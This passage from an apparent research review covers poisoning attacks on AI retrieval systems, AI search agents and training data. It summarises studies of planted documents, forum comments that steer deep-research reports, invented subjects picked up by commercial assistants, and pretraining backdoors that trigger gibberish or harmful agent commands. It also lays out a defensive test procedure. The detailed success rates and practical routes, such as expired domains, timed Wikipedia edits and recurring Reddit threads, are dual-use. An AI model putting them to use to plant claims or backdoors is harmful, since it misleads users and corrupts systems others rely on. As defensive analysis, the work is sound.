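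The results of Lu and colleagues also vary between runs. With the same model, retriever and default settings, success on Natural Questions was 88% in the main experiment and 71% in a later one. This 17-point difference is larger than their lead over the best rival method, which was between 0 and 11 points.

### Fluent text and human reviewers

Some attack methods produce stilted text that a reviewer or a simple filter can catch. To avoid this, Qian started from an honest passage on the subject, adjusted it so that the retriever still ranked it highly, and added a sentence with the false claim. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so garbled writing scores high. The average perplexity was 32 for Qian's documents, 28 for ordinary passages, and 413 for documents made with the older five-text method.

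Ten people with language research experience rated 150 documents of each kind. They flagged 15% of Qian's documents as suspicious, 57% of those from the older method and 7% of the ordinary ones. The difference between 15% and 7% could be chance in a sample of this size. Either way, staff who try to spot planted documents by reading them would probably miss most of the well-written ones.

The attack needs the internal parameters of a retriever and about 15 minutes of computing per document. The documents reached the top ten results for 85% of questions on the retriever they were made for, and for 65% on average when Qian tested them on five other retrievers.

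The 57.5% success rate probably somewhat overstates the effect of the planted claims. In one control, Qian planted adjusted documents without the false claim, and the judge still counted 21% of answers as endorsing the claim. Qian does not report the rate with nothing planted, which would help explain this result.

### What the attacker knows, and how much of the store is affected

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much the attacker knew about the query. They used SciFact, which has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, and NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents on nutrition and health and 323 queries. The planted documents contained some or all of the words in a query, and the system returned ten documents.

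When the attacker knew the full query, a planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact query. In a test of 162 longer queries, which averaged about eleven meaningful words each, an attacker who knew two of those words, picked at random, got a planted document into the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. An attacker who can guess the subject of a question and a few of its terms therefore doesn't need the exact wording. Many NFCorpus queries have only two or three meaningful words, so knowing two of them often means knowing the whole query.

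Sung and colleagues also compared attacking one query with attacking every query at once. The figures below are for five planted documents per query and a retriever that combines word matching with a simple measure of meaning.

| Store and attack | Planted share of the store | Planted documents in the top ten, on average | Queries with a relevant honest document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
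| SciFact, nothing planted | 0% | 0 | 66% |
| SciFact, one query attacked | 0.10% | 5.0 | 55% |
| SciFact, all queries attacked | 22% | 6.3 | 41% |
| NFCorpus, nothing planted | 0% | 0 | 62% |
| NFCorpus, one query attacked | 0.14% | 4.2 | 55% |
| NFCorpus, all queries attacked | 31% | 6.2 | 52% |

The share of the corpus that is planted is a poor measure of risk. On SciFact, it rises more than 200-fold between the second and third rows, but the top ten results contain only about one more planted document. The wider attack adds interference, because documents planted for one query also turn up for others and push out legitimate ones.

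Planting more documents for the same query can also displace honest ones. On SciFact, one planted document reached the top ten every time, and planting five cut the share of queries that still had a relevant honest document from 65% to 55%.

The study tests only retrieval, so it can't show how often a model would have adopted anything in the retrieved documents. Its document stores are also small, so its results apply better to a company's document collection than to the web.

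### Steering opinion across a topic

Some attackers may want a system to sound slightly more favourable or hostile about a person, company or policy whenever anyone asks about a related topic. None of these answers has to be false, so they can all pass a check of individual facts.

In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 topics in politics, sport, entertainment and society. They expanded each topic into related subjects, which gave 5,843 questions (an average of 146 per topic), and built a store of about 679,000 passages from web search results. The attacker could plant ten documents per topic. Another model classified each answer as opposed, neutral or supportive.

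Depending on the retriever and the direction of the attack, planted text reached the model for 13% to 44% of questions, and the answer moved towards the attacker's view on 12% to 33%. Ten documents written for the main question alone, using the method of Zou and colleagues, reached the model for 1% to 14% of questions.

Part of these shifts is ordinary variation. With one retriever, 4.5% of answers moved in the attacker's direction even though those ten documents reached the model for only 0.8% of questions. Subtracting four to six percentage points gives a more realistic estimate of the planted text's effect, and removes much of the measured shift where the attack was weakest.

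Gong and colleagues also ran a study with 81 students, who asked a system about Joe Biden and LeBron James. Of those who used the manipulated version, 52% moved towards the attacker's view. In a separate group that looked for manipulation in the same system, 22% correctly named the target in the Biden case and 7% in the James case. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 27 people, so these figures are rough. Nobody measured whether the changes in opinion lasted.

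### What laboratory success rates leave out

Nearly all of these experiments start with the planted document already in the store. Lu and colleagues say their study doesn't cover whether a real system would give an outsider this access. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that figure doesn't apply to a private store, where access depends on who can submit documents and who checks them.

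The experiments also tend to use few competing documents. Qian tested the effect of size by growing a store from 100,000 to 21 million passages, with one planted document per question. The planted document still reached the top ten for 74% of questions, down from 86%, and endorsement of the false answer fell from 60% to 42%.

Many systems split documents into short passages before indexing them and then rerank the results, but much of the earlier research skipped one or both steps. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks degrade severely under these conditions, although a new attack designed for them recovered much of the loss. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 156,000 documents from a network security company, where an attack carried over from another collection never succeeded but one adapted to the company's documents ranked first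 or second every time. Across five models, success ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4, so newer models have not removed the problem. Parts of that study used as few as nine trials.

Most of these omissions make the laboratory figures too high for a large document store with many pages on each subject. They matter much less for a small company store with two pages on a subject, which may closely resemble the laboratory setup, though its owner would have to measure to know.

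### A test for the owner of a store

The procedure below adapts Dahal and Xiong's matched comparison, in which the system receives the same question with and without planted text.

1. Copy the store, the index and the full pipeline, including the splitting and reranking steps, the model and its standing instructions. Never insert test documents into the live store.
2. Choose about 200 questions from real user logs. Include subjects that the store covers well and subjects it barely covers, and give extra places to questions where a wrong answer would cost money or hurt someone. Keep several phrasings of each.
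3. Run every question on the clean copy, twice. The differences between the two runs show how much answers vary with nothing planted.
4. Write one harmless document per question that contradicts the store on a small detail, such as a room number or a form's reference code. Keep the label that marks it as a test in the document's metadata, because a visible label would change both the similarity score and the model's reaction. Invented subjects are a poor choice, since no honest document competes with them.
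5. Have one person write documents with the exact question in hand and another with only the subject. The difference shows how much protection comes from users' unpredictable wording.
6. Insert the documents for one question at a time, so that they don't interfere with other questions or make up an unrealistic share of the store.
7. Record whether the planted document reached the model after reranking, and separately whether the answer endorsed the detail. Have a person check a sample of these judgements.
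8. Where the answer did endorse it, run the question again with the planted document removed from the retrieved list and nothing put in its place. If the answer stays the same, the document didn't cause it. In the HotpotQA test with one planted text, 45 of 46 newly wrong answers changed back.

For example, suppose an owner gets these invented results with one planted document per question:

| Subjects | Questions | Document reached the model | Answer endorsed the detail | Exposure rate | Adoption rate among exposed | Overall |
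|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 100 | 30 | 12 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Barely covered | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 110 | 72 | 55% | 65% | 36% |

In every row, the overall rate is the exposure rate multiplied by the adoption rate, apart from rounding. The 65% adoption rate in the last row has to be calculated from the 110 exposed questions. Averaging 40% and 75% would give 57.5%, and an overall rate of about 32% instead of 36%. With that many questions, the 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so small changes between tests mean little.

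Keeping the rates separate helps the owner decide where to focus. Adding honest pages on the barely covered subjects might halve exposure there, which would cut the overall rate from 36% to 21% even if adoption stayed the same. Halving the adoption rate on well-covered subjects would cut the overall rate only to 33%.

Opinion steering needs a different measure, because there is no single detail to look for. The owner can ask 50 or more questions about a topic, have a model classify the stance of each answer, and compare a run with the planted documents to two runs without them. A shift counts only if it is clearly larger than the difference between the two clean runs.

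All of these figures are for documents already in the store. If reviewers let through one in ten planted submissions, a single attempt at one of these questions succeeds 3.6% of the time. Someone who can submit 20 documents without anybody noticing the pattern has an 88% chance of getting at least one past the reviewers. The owner should therefore also test the submission process, by sending harmless planted documents through the normal channel to a test copy of the store and counting how many arrive.

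## Planted text on the open web

The owner of a document store can plant test documents in a copy of it, but nobody can copy the open web, so every study of AI search tools leaves out part of the process. The earliest studies gave a model a fixed set of pages and reworded one of them. Later studies either added planted text to a search tool's results without publishing it online, or published invented claims on real sites and then asked commercial assistants about them.

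### Rewording a page the model already has

Pranjal Aggarwal and others introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023), where they tested nine ways of rewriting a web page so that AI answers would use more of it. In the main experiment, as Martinez (2026) describes it in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, GPT-3.5 received the top five Google results for each question, one of them reworded, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers measured each page's share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. An unchanged page averaged 19.3%, and adding quotations raised its share to 27.2%.

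That relative gain of 41% is the main source of the "up to 40%" figure that people now quote when promising high rankings in ChatGPT. But the experiment gave the model the page directly, so it couldn't show whether a search tool would have found the page. The experiment also didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true, so its results don't distinguish the effect of accurate additions from that of invented ones.

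Repeating keywords, an old search trick, lowered a page's share to 17.7%. Because the five shares add up to 100%, a page can gain share only if others lose it. Adding references raised the fifth-ranked page's share by 115% and cut the first-ranked page's by 30%. The researchers also tested 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool, but they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

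Other early studies planted instructions instead of evidence, and so are closer to prompt injection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) summarise two of them in *C-SEO Bench*. Nestaas and others wrote instructions into 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news so that a model would rank a competitor lower. Pfrommer and others tested an automated method for generating such instructions on about 1,000 products in five categories. Both studies showed that the attack was feasible on narrow sets of pages.

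Puerto and colleagues then retested the honest rewriting methods on a much broader set of more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering shopping, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. They measured whether rewording a page made the answer cite it earlier. Most methods had little or no effect, and the gains shrank as more pages used the same method. Moving a page earlier in the list that the model reads helped far more.

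The two sets of results measure different outcomes, so the second doesn't refute the first. Still, they suggest that a page's wording matters less than whether a search tool ranks the page and how high. Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found none that demonstrated a stable, lasting effect across several platforms on whether these tools find a page.

### The same editable pages keep coming back

Instead of trying to get a new page found, an attacker can add text to a page that AI systems already retrieve. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this on agents that answer one question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. These agents might seem protected, since no single page should matter much among dozens and an outsider can't predict the searches.

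The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a broadband contract, through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers also collected the citations that two commercial agents gave for the same questions.

| System | Editable share of pages retrieved | Editable share of citations | Editable pages cited for two or more questions on a topic |
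|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 47 |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 160 |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 18 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 12.1% | 102 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | 0.4% | Not analysed |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the editable pages that the open systems retrieved. The researchers measured how useful a page would be to an attacker by its recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which a system retrieves it. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1. A single comment on such a page could affect an answer however the user phrased the question.

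The number of recurring editable pages varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 on cancelling a Comcast service, but no system retrieved more than one on weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities' sites dominate those results. The researchers chose topics where they expected forum content and a risk of harm, so the shares in the table are probably higher than they would be for an average question.

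OpenAI's 0.4% is three citations out of 748. The agent may rarely retrieve such pages, or it may read them and cite something else. Outsiders can see only the citations, so the low figure is encouraging but doesn't rule out planted text reaching the model.

### Simulated comments in real search results

The researchers simulated planted text without posting anything online. They put a program between each open system and its search results, and that program added the text to what the system received only when a search returned a chosen page. The text was about 13 words promoting an invented business or product, and it came after the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows for each result.

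No report named the invented product unless the planted text had reached the system, so the overall rate splits exactly into the two rates defined at the start:

mention rate = exposure rate × conditional mention rate

For Co-STORM with one altered page per topic, this gives 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who posted throughout a forum community, such as a subreddit.

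| System | Where the planted text was | Exposure rate | Conditional mention rate | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Whole community | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Whole community | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Whole community | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

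Wider posting helped against the first two systems but not against OmniThink, where exposure rose by half but the conditional mention rate fell by more than a third. OmniThink uses only the passages that most closely match each section of its report, which excluded some of the planted text. Co-STORM takes every snippet into its notes, so it cited an altered page every time it retrieved one.

Some design choices favour the attacker. The researchers picked each target from pages that the same system had retrieved for the same questions in earlier clean runs, whereas an outsider with only a search engine would choose less well. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted text after seeing four fifths of the questions. Other choices work against the attacker, mainly always placing the text at the end, where a system is most likely to cut it off.

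Planted text also had less effect in full pages than in short snippets. Thirteen words make up a large part of a 25-word extract but very little of a full discussion. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, the planted text was between 0.5% and 3.9% of the text the systems read. They describe the conditional mention rates as comparable to or modestly lower than those for one altered snippet, but this test altered three pages per topic. With three full threads altered instead of three snippets, the overall mention rate fell from 40.9% to 18.8% for Co-STORM, from 45.8% to 30.7% for STORM and from 32.8% to 18.3% for OmniThink. The full-thread figures are probably the better guide to commercial agents that fetch whole pages with their own crawlers.

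The subject also affected whether a system used the text. Once exposed, the three systems named an invented roadside-assistance firm in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. The researchers guess that a new local service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while models are more likely to discount an unknown coin. Some of these rates are based on about ten reports.

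### A fake supplement

After an early draft of the Cornell Tech study became public, moderators of medical-supplement subreddits reported that people were already planting this kind of text, and changed their rules. In response, the researchers ran a larger test on supplements. They collected 460 questions from posts in which Reddit users were deciding whether to take a substance, mostly compounds with little good evidence behind them. They ran the questions through Co-STORM with planted snippets that favoured a nonexistent compound.

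The planted text reached the system for 99 of the 460 questions, an exposure rate of 21.5%. The compound's name appeared in 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%), or about 10% of all reports. Exposure was much lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied and no single page recurred across them. The mention rate among exposed reports was close to Co-STORM's earlier 50.6%.

The study describes this as recommending the fake compound 10% of the time, but the test just searched for the compound's name. In the researchers' example, the report says only that some users had switched to the compound. That is still harmful, because a reader may look for it, but a count of actual recommendations would be lower.

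### What the three defence tests found

The simplest protection is to refuse pages that the public can edit. The researchers blocked eight domains in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran the 176 questions. This stops the attack on those sites, but the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and Co-STORM didn't run more searches to make up the difference.

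Blocking editable sites lowered a grading model's average score for the reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety by 3%. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because their measures barely capture what forum posts contribute, such as first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about cancelling a contract, where the company's own pages may leave out the difficulties, but it is their judgement rather than a result. An operator could reasonably block such sites for medical questions and keep them for restaurant recommendations. Blocking also doesn't stop text planted on editable sites that are missing from the blocklist.

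They also considered having a language model check each retrieved snippet. They estimated that this would increase model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only editable pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They didn't measure how many planted snippets the check would catch.

Researchers tested three filters on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 genuine ones of the same length. The filters look for odd text using perplexity or a related measure, on the assumption that planted text is harder for a language model to predict. In this test it was easier to predict, because a language model had written it and real forum users write less smoothly. A filter set to remove the oddest text would have removed genuine posts and kept the planted ones.

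Reversing the filter to flag unusually smooth text would help only a little. The best of the three would then rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reversed filter would also penalise people who write well or use a grammar tool.

In the last test, the researchers compared the finished report from each successful attack with the clean report on the same question. Similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the system, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. A filter that looks for unusual reports would therefore miss the manipulated ones.

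The comparison is weaker than it looks because the clean reports in each pair answered different questions, which lowers their similarity. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. The practical conclusion probably still holds, since one added recommendation barely changes the overall meaning of a long report.

### Real posts about invented subjects

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published their material and then tested commercial assistants with it. They first put 120 questions to ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek, and recorded 17,211 citations. On Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, 20 sites supplied 70.8% of all citations. They then tried to post from new accounts on 22 platforms connected to frequently cited sites. Opening an account and posting were both fairly easy on 15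 of them.

For the main field test, the researchers invented ten harmless subjects and published one post about each on Sohu (a Chinese portal), YouTube and CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers), which they chose because posts there had done best in an earlier round. Over the next seven days they asked all ten assistants three questions a day about each subject, which gave 2,100 answers. Each post contained distinctive invented details, so the researchers could tell when an answer had used it.

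| Invented subject | Answers citing a planted post | Answers repeating a planted detail | Assistants that cited a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| Television show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
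| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 32.4% | 28.8% | 9 |

As far as the researchers could tell, the aroma storage box failed because the assistants misread its name or changed it, and so searched for other things. DeepSeek cited none of the ten subjects within a week, but this doesn't show that it resists planted text. In the first stage, it spread its citations more widely than the other assistants, with only 20.5% going to its top 20 sites, so posts on three sites may have had less chance of appearing.

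The researchers report a margin of error of ±2 percentage points for the 32.4%. This assumes the 2,100 answers are independent, but they aren't, because each subject had only three posts and the assistants answered the same three questions every day. Treating the ten subjects as the sample gives a range of roughly 21% to 44%. The result also applies only to questions about subjects nobody else had written about, with posts on sites the researchers already knew to be good choices.

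### Established subjects moved less

The earlier round gives the best available comparison with an established subject. Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine platforms. The articles covered an invented technical concept, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles on the debate included invented statistics. The assistants gave 1,004 answers in the first seven days.

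| Subject | Assistants that cited a planted article | Answers citing one | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 31 | 4 |
| Real debate | 3 | 16 | 3 |

The counts of planted details begin on the day an assistant first cited an article on that subject. The reported citation rates, 62.9% of answers on the concept and 18.8% on the debate, start from the same day and leave out every assistant that never cited the articles. If each subject accounted for a third of all the answers, the overall citation rates would be about 39% and 5%, and only about 1% of the answers on the debate would have repeated a planted detail. That 1% is more relevant to an operator worried about public controversies than any result from the ten invented subjects.

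As in a private document store, a planted page is easier to retrieve when few others cover the subject. The model then also has no other source to compare it with. This explains why, in the ten-subject test, almost as many answers repeated the planted details as cited the posts. On a widely covered subject like junior programmers, the model can draw on established articles.

A subject can be vulnerable to planted text even when many pages cover it. Plenty of people have written about cancelling a Comcast contract, but many of the pages that search engines return are open forum threads, where an attacker can post without having to get a new page to rank. A subject is safest when many independent pages cover it and outsiders can't post to or edit most of the ones that rank highly.

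### The hot dog ranking

Thomas Germain's ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, the single demonstration described earlier, was on a topic that was easy to dominate, as was the invented snack shop. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no search interest in it. Germain spent 20 minutes writing the article and based the ranking on a championship he had made up, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026).

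Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain also published an invented list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for it while interviewing him, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers as real people. These are newsworthy successes, and nobody has counted the failed attempts.

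Germain's personal website did much better than the self-hosted sites that Liu and colleagues tested. They wrote matched articles about five little-known travel destinations and placed one of each pair on a platform that assistants often cite and the other on a platform they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in all five cases. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before an assistant used one, and assistants cited none of 40 posts on a WordPress site within a week. Germain's site may already have had some standing with search engines, or his subject may have had even less competition. Publishing on one's own website isn't reliable.

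Germain advises users to trust AI answers more on questions like Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, and less on product recommendations, local businesses and recent news. The two larger studies mostly support this, although the Cornell Tech results suggest that a popular product category can also be vulnerable when forum threads rank highly.

### How long planted text lasts

None of the experiments shows how long an attack on the open web keeps working. The Cornell Tech researchers used search results from a single point in time. Liu and colleagues tracked their 27 articles for 15 days and deleted them all after day 11. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept when the measurements ended, but citations of those on the programming debate had stopped by the day after deletion.

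*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that AI search agents store the pages they fetch and share them across accounts, so one user can receive a copy made for another.

A single answer is poor evidence of whether an AI search tool still uses a planted page, because these tools change their sources constantly. Martinez cites a 45-day study of four AI search engines in which the sources for the same question overlapped by only about 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar figures. A planted page can be missing from today's answer and back in tomorrow's, so an operator has to ask the same question many times before concluding that the page is gone.

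The larger gap is moderation, because the Cornell Tech simulation assumes that every planted comment stays up, and most of the editable pages it relied on were on Reddit. When Liu and colleagues tried to post from new accounts, Reddit was one of the harder sites because it required a record of well-received contributions and posts were at high risk of deletion. They left Reddit out of their experiments, so neither study tested real planted comments there.

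Moderators would lower the success rate in proportion to the share of planted comments they remove, as reviewers do for a private store. If they removed four out of five before a search engine picked them up, the 30.7% success rate against Co-STORM would fall to about 6%. Repeated posting would offset some of that drop, though several similar comments promoting one product are easier to notice than one.

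The Cornell Tech researchers mention a single editor who created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. The articles went undiscovered for more than a decade. False articles on obscure subjects can survive because few readers know enough to object, and AI search tools also have the fewest other pages to use on those subjects.

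## How planted text gets from web pages into training

Planted web text lasts longer if a developer trains a model on it. Most web text enters a model through pretraining, the first stage of training. It can also enter later, when developers reward a model for answers it built from web searches, or when the program that scores those answers reads web text. Researchers have measured the effect of planted text in pretraining in some detail, but there is much less evidence about its effect through rewards.

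### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get material into a training set, which earlier work had mostly assumed was possible. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, possibly years after the maintainers collected the list. In the meantime some domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses.

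"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) reports that less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. In a test on a private copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, replacing 1,000 images, far less than 0.01%, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The researchers checked two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

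Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers usually train on its official copies rather than the live site. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made these copies twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before the reversion keeps the bad text permanently. The copying followed a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They estimated that well-timed edits could have put planted text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, the figure Zou and colleagues cite. For other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these levels.

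A dataset's maintainers can protect a list of addresses by publishing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets now do this. But the hash also stops matching when a site merely resizes an image. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of them.

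Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a day's wait would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Waiting doesn't help with false articles that nobody notices, like the ones on Chinese Wikipedia.

### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express the size of a pretraining attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, which few attackers could produce and place. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a much smaller amount can work (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

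Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. A behaviour that appears only when the trigger does is called a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

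The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, planted fine-tuning examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

As with preference labels, the reason may be that ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in them counteracts the planted documents. If so, the figure of 250 shouldn't apply to false claims about subjects that many honest pages cover.

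Experiments with false facts suggest the same. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that making a model accept an invented fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, and that less plausible facts needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of belief in 40 false facts was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Both studies trained models directly on such documents instead of mixing them into a web-sized collection, so neither shows how many would be needed on the open web. Anthropic limits its 250-document claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

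An attacker might also want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the corrupted share of their training data rose. The damage grew smoothly with the share, at a rate that depended on the model's size and how far training had gone. The experiments used larger shares than targeted attacks need, and didn't test whether the number of corrupted documents matters separately from their share.

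### Whether a comment reaches the training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a public comment section would get that far. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and replaced existing comments with planted text in their own saved copies. Their estimate multiplies three rates:

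0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section, the second is the share of planted comments that survived when software extracted the page's text, and the third is the share of those pages that passed an open developer's quality filters. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set.

That count includes pages that have no comments. Someone who posted only on pages with a comment section would need about 6,300 pages, if a crawler visited them all and every site accepted the comment. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would remove.

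In other tests, whether planted text reached the training data depended on its type. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another. Planted advertisements didn't reach the training data, because Common Crawl saves a page before its ads load.

### What survives the rest of training

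After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools, usually on data that outsiders can't write to. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive this later training, although further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted documents linking a trigger to a harmful command in the pretraining data for models of three sizes, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. Graf and colleagues ran a similar test with planted text that favoured one of two rival companies. The table gives results for the largest model in each experiment.

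| Experiment | What the planted text taught | Amount | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | A harmful command, triggered by something already on the target's computer | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents | Command appeared for 92.7% of prompts |
| Same | The same command, triggered by a rare string | 0.1% of tokens | 10.5% of prompts |
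| Same, one run | The same command, triggered by a rare string | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | A preference for one company | 0.1% of tokens | Preference up 2.6 points, compared with 19 points before instruction training |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so a 92.7% success rate could mean that the command appeared in as few as 8% of single attempts. Even that lower rate is alarming for an agent that many people use all day. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general ability, so capability tests would not reveal this attack either.

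These figures show that the number 250 is a poor guide to harmful behaviour. With ten times as many documents, the harmful command appeared for barely 1% of prompts, and the strongest result required about 2,000 times as many.

The two experiments had opposite results as models grew. The harmful command survived on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7% at 4 billion. For the preference for a company, about 40% of the effect was left in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Clean instruction training may dilute a general preference but have no effect on a trigger it doesn't contain. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in model size and in how they measured success. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that a backdoor's success dropped most when the model learned from example answers,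 and that some attacks remained after reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a model for what it finds

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to search. The model writes a query, reads the results, may search again, and then answers. In a common design, the reward is 1 if the answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. The developer has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces what it did in the better attempts, including relying on particular pages.

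Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, and four of them rely on a particular site. Three of those four are right, and so is one of the other four. The average reward is 0.5, so training pushes towards each right attempt with a weight of 0.5 and away from each wrong one with the same weight. The attempts that used the site get a net push of +1 and the others get −1, so the model becomes more likely to rely on that site and perhaps on sites like it.

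A site loses trust when it gives false answers to questions whose right answers developers know. An attacker would do better with a site that is accurate wherever developers are likely to check and false elsewhere, much like a spammer's honey pot. This is an inference from how the training works. A brief literature search found no experiment in which outsiders planted pages during such training.

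*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied search agents trained on a clean, fixed copy of Wikipedia. At test time, it added up to eight reworded copies of a false claim and left the correct passage in place. Eight copies overturned 66% of the answers that Search-R1, a publicly released agent, had previously got right. The figure was 61% for the model Search-R1 was trained from, so most of the weakness existed before the reward training, which made it slightly worse.

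The researchers also trained the same base model themselves, on right answers. The trained version found the correct passage in 31% of cases, compared with 20% for the base model. But when it missed that passage, it repeated the false claim 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the base model. Training had improved its searching but also made it more likely to rely on whatever it found first.

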